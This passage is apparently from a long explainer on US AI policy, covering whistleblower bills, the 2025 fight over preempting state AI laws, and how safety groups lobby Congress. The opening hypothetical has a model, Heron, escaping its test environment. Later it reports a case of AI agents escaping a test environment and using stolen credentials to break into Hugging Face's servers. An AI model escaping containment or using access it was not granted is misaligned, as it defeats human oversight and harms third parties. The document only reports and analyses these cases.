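Suppose that Heron, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, is very good at breaking into computers. An engineer in California who maintains the developer's servers finds a flaw that would let Heron out of its test environment and onto the internet. The engineer's manager refuses to delay the tests to fix it. The refusal breaks no law and no promise in the company's published safety framework. The engineer tells the Justice Department, and two weeks later the company fires the engineer, citing poor performance.

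Existing federal law offers little protection to AI company employees who report safety concerns. Federal workers who warn of a danger of the kind Grassley's bill describes can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, but that law does not reach private companies. Private-sector laws mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and do not cover reports of a flaw in a test environment.

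California's frontier law comes closer to protecting the engineer. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". But the engineer probably isn't a covered employee, because the job is maintaining servers, not assessing or managing safety risks. A colleague on the safety team would be covered, but only for reporting a danger that could plausibly reach the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower statute does not protect either of them, because the company has not broken the law.

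Grassley's bill would protect both. If the engineer earned $400,000 a year and found an equally good job after six months, the lost pay would be $200,000 and the company would owe twice that, plus interest and legal costs. That sum might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It is also small compared with the value of the shares that Kokotajlo risked, although a court might count lost shares in the compensation.

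| What the whistleblower does | California law | Grassley's bill | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee reports a legal but catastrophic danger to the Justice Department | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Server engineer reports the same danger | Probably not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Safety employee reports a serious danger below the catastrophic threshold | Probably not protected | Protected | Not protected |
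| Either employee reports a violation of federal law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Either employee tells a journalist about a legal danger | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Another difficulty is that the bill protects only "lawful" disclosures. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. If the engineer attached confidential test results to the report, the company could argue that sending them was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not apply. A court might well reject that argument, but few employees would want to be the first to take that risk.

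### The weaker House clause

The whistleblower section of the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 covered only people who report violations of federal law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called this "a serious defect". Bullock (2026) explained in *Congress Should Do Something* that state laws already protect such reports, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live, so the federal clause would have added little. He described Grassley's bill as the gold standard and reported that Trahan's office might be willing to change the draft.

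Bullock's criticism seems right, and the weaker clause is odd because Obernolte is also the lead sponsor of the House version of Grassley's bill, which contains the stronger standard. He introduced it in May 2025, on the same day as Grassley's, and BillTrack50 lists six Democrats and one other Republican as co-sponsors. Perhaps he expected that bill to deal with the matter separately, or perhaps the stronger standard was dropped in negotiations over a much larger package.

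The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July did not fix the clause. It turned only one part of the June draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes nine sections, none on whistleblowers. The bill could still affect whistleblowers indirectly. California protects covered employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the state's frontier law. If Congress displaced that law's rules on transparency and incident reporting, developers would have far fewer rules to break, and the protection for reporting violations would lose most of its value. The protection for reporting catastrophic dangers would probably survive.

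Meanwhile, in June 2026, Grassley and Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence act. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill had already covered them.

### The dismissals of 2026

Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show what the bill could and couldn't do. In January the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denied the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Under Grassley's bill, she would only have to show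 that she had reported a covered danger to a superior and that the report had contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

The second dispute grew out of an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. Saunders had warned the Senate about AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

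On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

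*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the fullest account of both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also feared that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

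OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a company that lets in outside investigators needs its staff to respect limits on what they share. But the company did not say what the information was or which limits the researchers had crossed, so outsiders cannot judge whether dismissing them was fair. The researchers' fear about their colleagues could be justified even if OpenAI was right about the policies, because employees who cannot tell what they are allowed to share will probably tell outside evaluators less than the rules permit.

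Grassley's bill might not have helped the three researchers, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of Congress. Their lawyers could argue that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI and had authority to look into the problem, which would make them permitted internal contacts. That argument would be awkward because METR's value lies in its independence. The researchers would have a better case if they had also raised a specific danger with their managers and could link that to the firings. The frontier laws and bills of 2026 increasingly depend on outside auditors and evaluators, so leaving them off the list of protected recipients is now a bigger gap than when Grassley wrote the bill.

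David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned that autumn and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote him as saying that his colleagues tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He complained about general working habits, so Grassley's bill would probably not have covered his complaint even if he had sent it to Congress.

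### Support, objections and status

Whistleblower organisations and safety groups both back the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill, said in a statement published by Sen. Coons's office (2025) that employees had "firsthand knowledge" of practices that might endanger the public. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center. Safety groups can easily support the bill because it requires no new agency and no agreement on how dangerous AI is.

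Some supporters want the bill to go further. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, wants it to forbid companies from discouraging protected reports, following a securities rule. Under the current text, a company could still ask employees to sign a gag clause that it could not enforce against a protected report, and an employee who didn't know the clause was unenforceable might keep quiet. AIWI also wants the bill to protect public warnings when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, much as the 2024 letter proposed.

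Employers can object that the bill is too broad because it covers every industry. This objection has some force, and Congress could meet it by limiting the bill to frontier developers. Employers can also object that safety researchers disagree about which dangers are substantial, so an employee who lost an internal argument about a release could take it to Congress and then claim protection from dismissal. This objection is less persuasive because the bill restricts outside reports to officials, who can ignore a weak one, and does not let the employee stop the release.

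The bill has made little progress despite having sponsors in both parties. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, not the committee Grassley chairs. The 22 groups therefore addressed their letter to its chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the bill still in that committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. The House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Both versions will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress first passes the bill or includes its language in another law.

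## The deregulatory turn and the fight over state laws, 2025

In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but by June 2025 it was trying to stop Congress from blocking the states' AI laws. The change was mostly due to the election, which left Republicans in control of the White House and both chambers. The new administration saw AI regulation mainly as a handicap in a race with China. Safety groups could no longer expect a strong federal law soon, so the frontier AI bills then moving through the California and New York legislatures mattered much more to them.

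### The new administration's policy

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results, so revoking it ended the only federal reporting duty aimed at frontier models. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation, but the centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

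The administration published its main policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July. It opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". As CSIS noted, the plan recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether those rules interfere with the FCC's work.

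Other parts were much closer to what safety groups wanted. The plan calls for investment in controlling AI systems and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also calls for the government to be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. Safety groups and their allies had asked for much of this in letters and Senate testimony in 2024, and could welcome it with few reservations. But the plan puts no new safety duties on developers, and a year later CSIS still found few details of how the administration would carry out these proposals.

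### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans added a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that contained much of Trump's domestic agenda. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

Under the ban in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), no state or local government could, for ten years, enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any software that uses statistics to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so the ban covered many tools that few people would call AI. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its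 computer systems, partly with commercial AI.

The exceptions were narrow. States could enforce laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, as long as those laws put no special requirements or fees on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) also listed "generally applicable laws", which treat AI like anything else, among the exceptions. The drafting made that uncertain, because the clause on such laws was one of several conditions that a law had to meet all at once, including that its main purpose be to help AI. A general consumer protection law would have failed that condition, so its defenders would have had to argue that it did not regulate AI.

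States could also have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty, which would have given them an odd incentive to turn civil rules into crimes. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed rely on civil fines, so the laws' main duties would have been unenforceable until mid-2035. In Bullock's words, Congress would have replaced them with "essentially nothing".

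Supporters wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. PolitiFact quoted Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing two years earlier, on the difficulty of working out "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations". Cruz said that a patchwork would drive AI development abroad and make the US lose the race to China. The measure was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

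The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for subjects such as hiring software, where states have taken different approaches. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the three frontier laws ended up with nearly the same wording.

### Turning a ban into a grant condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which protects some budget bills from a filibuster, so they needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of these bills if they are mainly about policy and only incidentally about money. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. The House's ban probably would have broken the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

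Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal funding. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Cruz's text renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million to the programme's existing $42.45 billion. It also set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure agreements. Sources told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision get past the parliamentarian, since parts of the section now had a small, measurable effect on the budget.

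Cruz said that the pause would bind only states that took some of the new $500 million. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text reached the whole BEAD programme. She gave the example of Utah, which had been allocated $317 million but had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Under the new text, Utah could not pass it on until it certified that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the extra money. The Commerce Department could also take back the $317 million and reissue it with the AI condition attached. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought a court would probably read the text Cantwell's way.

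The moratorium's effect depended on this drafting question. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, and California would hardly have given up its AI laws for that. If Cantwell was right, Utah stood to lose about thirty times as much. On 27 June, Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian would allow the condition only if it applied to the new $500 million alone.

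Arnold and Bullock found a second problem. Losing a grant was supposed to be the only penalty for a state that broke the terms, but the text flatly forbade states to enforce their AI laws, and courts have let companies sue under similar wording in an airline law. An AI company might therefore have asked a federal court to block a state law, or used the moratorium as a defence when a state sued it.

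### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

The opposition was much broader than the AI safety movement. A release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the provision. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, both think tanks, also opposed it. According to Axios (2025), Republican senators worried about losing AI laws their own states valued and about the threat to broadband grants. News From The States expected Hawley, Moran and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to vote against it.

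Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important dissenter. Her state has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that protects performers against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt several kinds of law, including laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

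That condition could have undone the exemptions. A state law requiring chatbots to recognise when a child talks about suicide and respond in a certain way, for example, would burden AI far more than anything else, because the state wrote it for AI. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made this argument in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the same collection that even the ELVIS Act would not be exempt.

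Blackburn withdrew from the deal the following night. She told the Senate that the deal still had "problems with the language" and that she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said the deal would otherwise have passed easily, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Both accounts may be partly true, since the groups objected within a day of the deal to the same wording that Blackburn then rejected, but no record shows which of them she listened to.

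She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski co-sponsored it, as did several Democrats. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Accounts differ on whether the proposed moratorium was still ten years long by then or had been cut to five. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

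### How to read the 99 to 1 vote

The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the deal collapsed, its remaining supporters had little to gain by defending it, and some probably preferred to be on the winning side. The Center for American Progress, which had opposed the moratorium, also rejected the idea that nearly every senator was against such a ban. It attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had to write the provision to satisfy the budget rules.

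A rough count suggests that the moratorium was at risk of defeat even if Blackburn had stuck to the compromise. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted with six Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Murkowski, Hawley, Moran and Johnson), the amendment had 53 votes, two more than it needed. It would still have had enough without Blackburn, unless the compromise had also won over some of the other five. Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily therefore looks doubtful.

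The vote is poor evidence of support for federal regulation. Senators voted to leave state laws alone, which even a Republican who dislikes all federal regulation could support. The debate was mostly about children, musicians, robocalls and broadband, and nobody had to take a position on catastrophic risk. The episode does show that a proposal to preempt state laws without setting federal rules in their place could not pass the Senate, even when it needed only a simple majority rather than the 60 votes an ordinary bill would need.

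Republican leaders kept trying to limit state AI laws. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican chairing the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told reporters "We're still gonna work it", according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Three weeks after the vote, in a speech on the Action Plan, Trump asked for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", as quoted in R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. In September, Cruz included the idea in his own legislative framework.

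### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans were considering adding preemption to the annual defence authorisation act, and Trump publicly backed the idea. The defence act is not a budget reconciliation bill, so the drafters could write an outright ban instead of presenting it as a grant condition. But they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and they were offering Democrats very little. Members of both parties objected, and in early December Scalise conceded that preemption would not be in the bill. A year earlier, a few Republican senators had kept the AI Safety Institute out of the defence act in much the same way. Keeping a disputed measure out of a must-pass bill is easier than getting one in, and in 2025 this helped the safety groups.

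The White House had a second plan. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and the administration apparently paused it while Congress argued, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed a revised version on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text, relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

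- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is unlawful for some other reason.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
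- States on that list would lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

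The order specifically criticises only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, but its passages on disclosure could easily apply to the frontier laws, which mostly require developers to publish and report information. Much of the order's legal basis is weak. Congress had just refused to tie broadband money to state AI laws, so a state that loses funding has a good argument in court. The FCC's authority over AI models is also doubtful, because its job is to regulate communications. The order could still discourage a state that needed the money or did not want to pay for a lawsuit. New York's governor nevertheless signed the RAISE Act later that month.

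Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The framework was not to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. The leaked draft had contained no such exceptions, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Adding them suggests that the White House had learned from the Blackburn episode. The order made no exception for catastrophic risk, though it left room for other exceptions.

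### The recommendation of March 2026

The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 20 March and contains no bill text. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states should not regulate AI development, burden people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers when somebody else uses their model unlawfully.

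The ban on regulating development is the most direct threat to the frontier laws. In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Kraus (2026) thought California's rules on safety frameworks were more likely to be targeted than its rules on incident reporting, because the frameworks cover how a company builds its models. The clause on other people's conduct would limit state liability laws. If a criminal used Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to shut down a hospital's computers, the state could prosecute the criminal but could not penalise the developer for releasing Heron without adequate safeguards.

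The White House justified the ban on the grounds that AI development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. That is a good argument for federal rules, and many safety advocates would agree with it, but the recommendation proposes hardly any for catastrophic risk. Under it, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and to plan for "potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. The recommendation opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and favors using existing regulators, which mostly oversee particular industries and none of which is responsible for frontier developers.

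House Speaker Mike Johnson and Cruz supported the recommendation, and Cantwell said it "identifies key areas to address". But Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) pointed out that it left the old disputes over children and state law unresolved. Kraus noticed a new ambiguity, because Trump's order had protected state child safety laws in general, while the recommendation protects "generally applicable" ones, which might exclude any law written specifically for AI. The same question had helped defeat the compromise in June.

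### What safety groups could ask for

Defending state laws was the most urgent task in 2025 and also the most successful. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for it in its June report and in its statement against the Blackburn-Cruz deal. The states were the only governments in the country likely to pass binding frontier rules soon, and California did so less than three months after the Senate vote. State laws also give Congress a reason to negotiate, because companies that want a single national rule have to offer something for it. But a state has limited power over these companies. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complied with California's law by publishing a cursory framework with little detail on how the company handles risk, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

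Safety groups sought Republican sponsors because no bill could pass without Republican votes. Several Republicans were willing to sponsor bills, including Grassley on whistleblowers and Hawley on compulsory evaluation. But the groups' allies had their own priorities. The deal that Blackburn briefly accepted was meant to protect children and musicians, and it did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. If Cruz had found wording that satisfied her, safety groups might have lost the frontier laws while many of their allies got what they wanted.

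Groups could also pursue narrow measures on testing and security, such as a legal basis for CAISI or the reintroduced TEST AI Act. These fitted the Action Plan and did not require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Bullock gives another reason to start with them. If AI becomes a serious national security problem, possibly within two years, the federal government will have to deal with it, because the states lack the staff and the authority. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should begin before the need is obvious. But like the testing bills of 2024, these measures would not give the centre the power to stop a release.

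The Center for AI Policy's revised bill of April 2025 still called for permits. If the group was right that permits were roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of human survival, the bill's poor prospects were no reason to drop them. Permits also looked more politically feasible a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, then said that the administration was studying a process under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Trump's June order made the process voluntary, but the White House had discussed an idea that was unthinkable months earlier.

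Some advocates were also willing to trade state laws for federal ones. Bullock wrote in July 2026 that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support or at least tolerate preemption if it were "one-to-one", meaning that Congress would displace only the states' rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits for catastrophic risk, and replace them with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. This would preempt much less than the White House wanted, since a ban on regulating "AI development" could also cover state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. But safety groups would then depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary had shown little interest in AI safety, to write and enforce the new rules.

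## How safety groups lobby congressional offices

Safety groups had to lobby Congress office by office, whether they wanted federal permits or one extra clause in a whistleblower bill. Congress has 535 voting members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. In the spring of 2025, the Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists to cover them all. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, gave the fullest account of this work that year in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of forum posts. He gives more figures than anyone else, but the first post was an appeal for donations, so his claims about results need some care.

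### One request, step by step

Grassley's whistleblower bill does not protect an employee who warns an independent evaluator about a danger, a gap that a safety group might want to close.

The group first has to choose an office. The Senate bill is in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where only members can vote to amend it, so the group looks for members who already care about the subject. Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski sat on the committee in 2025 and had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat on the committee, had co-sponsored the 2024 bill on extreme risks. The group would probably start with the Republicans, because a Republican chair decides whether the bill gets a markup.

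Next the group emails the staff member who handles technology or labour for the senator and asks for a meeting. The Center for AI Policy's meetings usually lasted half an hour. The center also met staff at happy hours and at panel briefings on subjects the staff already followed, such as education in September 2024 and music that November. It held eight of these briefings and reached more than 150 staff members. Catastrophic risk was not always the main subject. Green-Lowe said the briefings were mostly a way to meet people who would otherwise never have heard of the center.

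Lobbyists have to be quick because congressional staff have little time for each proposal. Green-Lowe imagined a staff member who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, spending 500 hours on technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if those are split among 25 AI proposals, each gets one. After interruptions, he thought, that hour shrinks to 20 or 30 minutes a year. No office divides its attention so evenly. A staff member whose senator is about to vote on a bill will spend days on it and may never look at most of the others, so the choice of office and the timing matter more.

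The lobbyist therefore leaves a short document behind. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* is a set of papers prepared for meetings in Washington, including a four-page brief for the office and a one-page card of reminders for the speaker. The brief, *AI Safety Briefing*, puts its conclusion first, which suits a busy reader. But compressing the evidence can lead an advocate to overstate it. Torres writes that AI systems have "crossed bioweapons-relevant thresholds" in safety tests, a stronger claim than Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could no longer rule out that a model would give significant help. A staff member who checks such a line and finds it overstated may distrust the rest.

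A good meeting also includes a request that the office can act on. In this case the group might ask the senator to co-sponsor the bill and offer an amendment at the markup. The group would bring the amendment's text, which might add a line for independent evaluators to the list of people an employee can safely tell. The text would also have to define "independent evaluator", since otherwise an employee could give confidential files to almost anyone who claimed to test AI.

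Safety groups benefit from having a smaller request ready, such as the "shovel-ready" proposals that the Center for AI Policy offered alongside its model bill in *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*.

The follow-up often takes months. One of the most common questions the Center for AI Policy heard was what some other group thought of its proposal. Offices also asked which part of the public the center represented. For the whistleblower amendment, the lobbyist might return with endorsements from the National Whistleblower Center and AIWI, an AI company's view of the definition, and the names of a few constituents willing to call. The staff member takes this to the legislative director and eventually to the senator.

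If the senator agrees, the group gets a co-sponsor or an amendment, or possibly a letter, which doesn't have to go through a committee. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, and the group recognised some language from its own candidate questionnaire. The group may well have influenced him, though many other people were also asking about those commitments.

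### Why staff matter more than members

A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and senators usually employ more. These staff read the bills, negotiate wording with other offices and advise the member on whether to sign. The member has to vote, raise money and visit constituents, so cannot follow the details of most bills. Torres's *Cheat Sheet* calls staff "gold" for testing new arguments, because they are candid about what works. A senator is more likely to thank the visitor and promise to think about it.

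Members make the final decisions, and they listen to each other. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a closed-door briefing for colleagues with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two others, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A senator's invitation can bring in colleagues whom a small advocacy group would struggle to reach.

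Because so much depends on congressional staff, safety groups hire former staffers. The Center for AI Policy's lobbyists had worked for House members of both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Klobuchar. Some donors also pay for fellows who work inside congressional offices, including those of all three senators Schumer had picked to work with him on AI. Critics quoted in POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* said this pushed lawmakers towards focusing on existential risk.

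### The Center for AI Policy's two years

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, hired to write legislation, ended up also running the group and raising money. The center reached its full size of ten only in January 2025 and averaged about six full-time staff.

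By May 2025 the group had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in the mainstream press, which is a lot for six people. Green-Lowe also wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over about eight quarters is around 50 a quarter, or fewer than one for every ten offices in Congress. He was probably thinking of the smaller number of offices and committees that do most of the work on AI.

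The number of meetings a group holds shows that it is active and has some access, but shows little about whether it changed anyone's mind. A meeting with a junior assistant counts the same as one with a committee's chief lawyer, and a fifth visit to a friendly office counts the same as a first visit to a hostile one. Green-Lowe conceded that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, because refusing is more trouble. He put more weight on repeated meetings with senior staff and on offices that came to his group for advice. Those are better signs, but they still show access rather than influence. A stronger test would be whether the offices a group visited later co-sponsored its bills more often than similar offices it did not visit. None of the groups appears to have published such a comparison.

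The best result the group claimed was that three offices had accepted its edits to their AI bills, including stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. Center for AI Policy's *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025* makes a similar claim about line edits. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break the confidence that lobbying depends on. The reason is fair, but without the names outsiders cannot check the claim or judge how much the edits mattered.

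None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but opponents such as Ted Cruz also helped stop AI bills that year.

The group also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The concern was that a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen and then order the DNA to make it by mail. Endorsing such a bill takes little effort, and a staff member who sees no endorsements may reasonably conclude that nobody cares about it.

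In 2025 several offices invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15 proposals. The group closed before Congress had finished any of them. One former employee, who still thought the work was valuable, wrote afterwards that nobody really knew how much impact the group had made.

### Briefings, lobby days, demonstrations and letters

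ControlAI's staff tell lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask for a worldwide ban on developing it, an approach Green-Lowe had rejected. He wrote that talk of a ban or pause tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When a reader asked what might change this, he guessed it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. ControlAI (2026) nonetheless reported in March 2026 that it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices.

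Both accounts could be accurate, because an office can listen politely to a warning about extinction and still do nothing about a ban. Green-Lowe's judgement may also have become outdated, because ControlAI began its American briefings in mid-2025, just as the Center for AI Policy was closing, and so was talking to staff who had seen more capable models. In 2026, IAPP reported that Senator Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

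There is better evidence of ControlAI's results in Britain than in the United States. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez described briefing more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies for ControlAI, and holding only eight meetings with staff alone. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about 48.5 per cent of lawmakers signed up to the campaign after a briefing. This is a high rate, but lawmakers who accept the invitation are probably more sympathetic to begin with, and supporting a campaign is easier than sponsoring a bill. The American figures are harder to interpret because ControlAI counts members of Congress and their staff together.

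PauseAI US relies on constituents. The wider PauseAI movement's *US Lobby Guide* explains to people with minimal experience how to set up a meeting with their representative's office, on the theory that members who want to be re-elected need to know what voters think. By the autumn of 2025, PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups and counted over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. A voter from the district has a standing with the office that a Washington lobbyist lacks. But a volunteer will usually struggle if a staff member asks how a clause would work, and a few visits don't prove that the issue will decide anyone's vote. The Center for AI Policy hoped to combine the two methods by bringing hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn of 2025, but ran out of money first.

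Demonstrations let staff watch a model do something instead of hearing about it. On 24 February 2025, teams from 14 universities set up interactive demonstrations of AI risks in a House office building. The Center for AI Policy reported in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* that many congressional staff came, along with Representative Bill Foster, who stayed for half an hour. Someone who had worked with the group recalled that one staff member called a demonstration "terrifying". Demonstrations make a strange risk feel real, but one chosen to alarm people can't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Foster was already interested in AI, so his visit is weak evidence that the event persuaded anyone.

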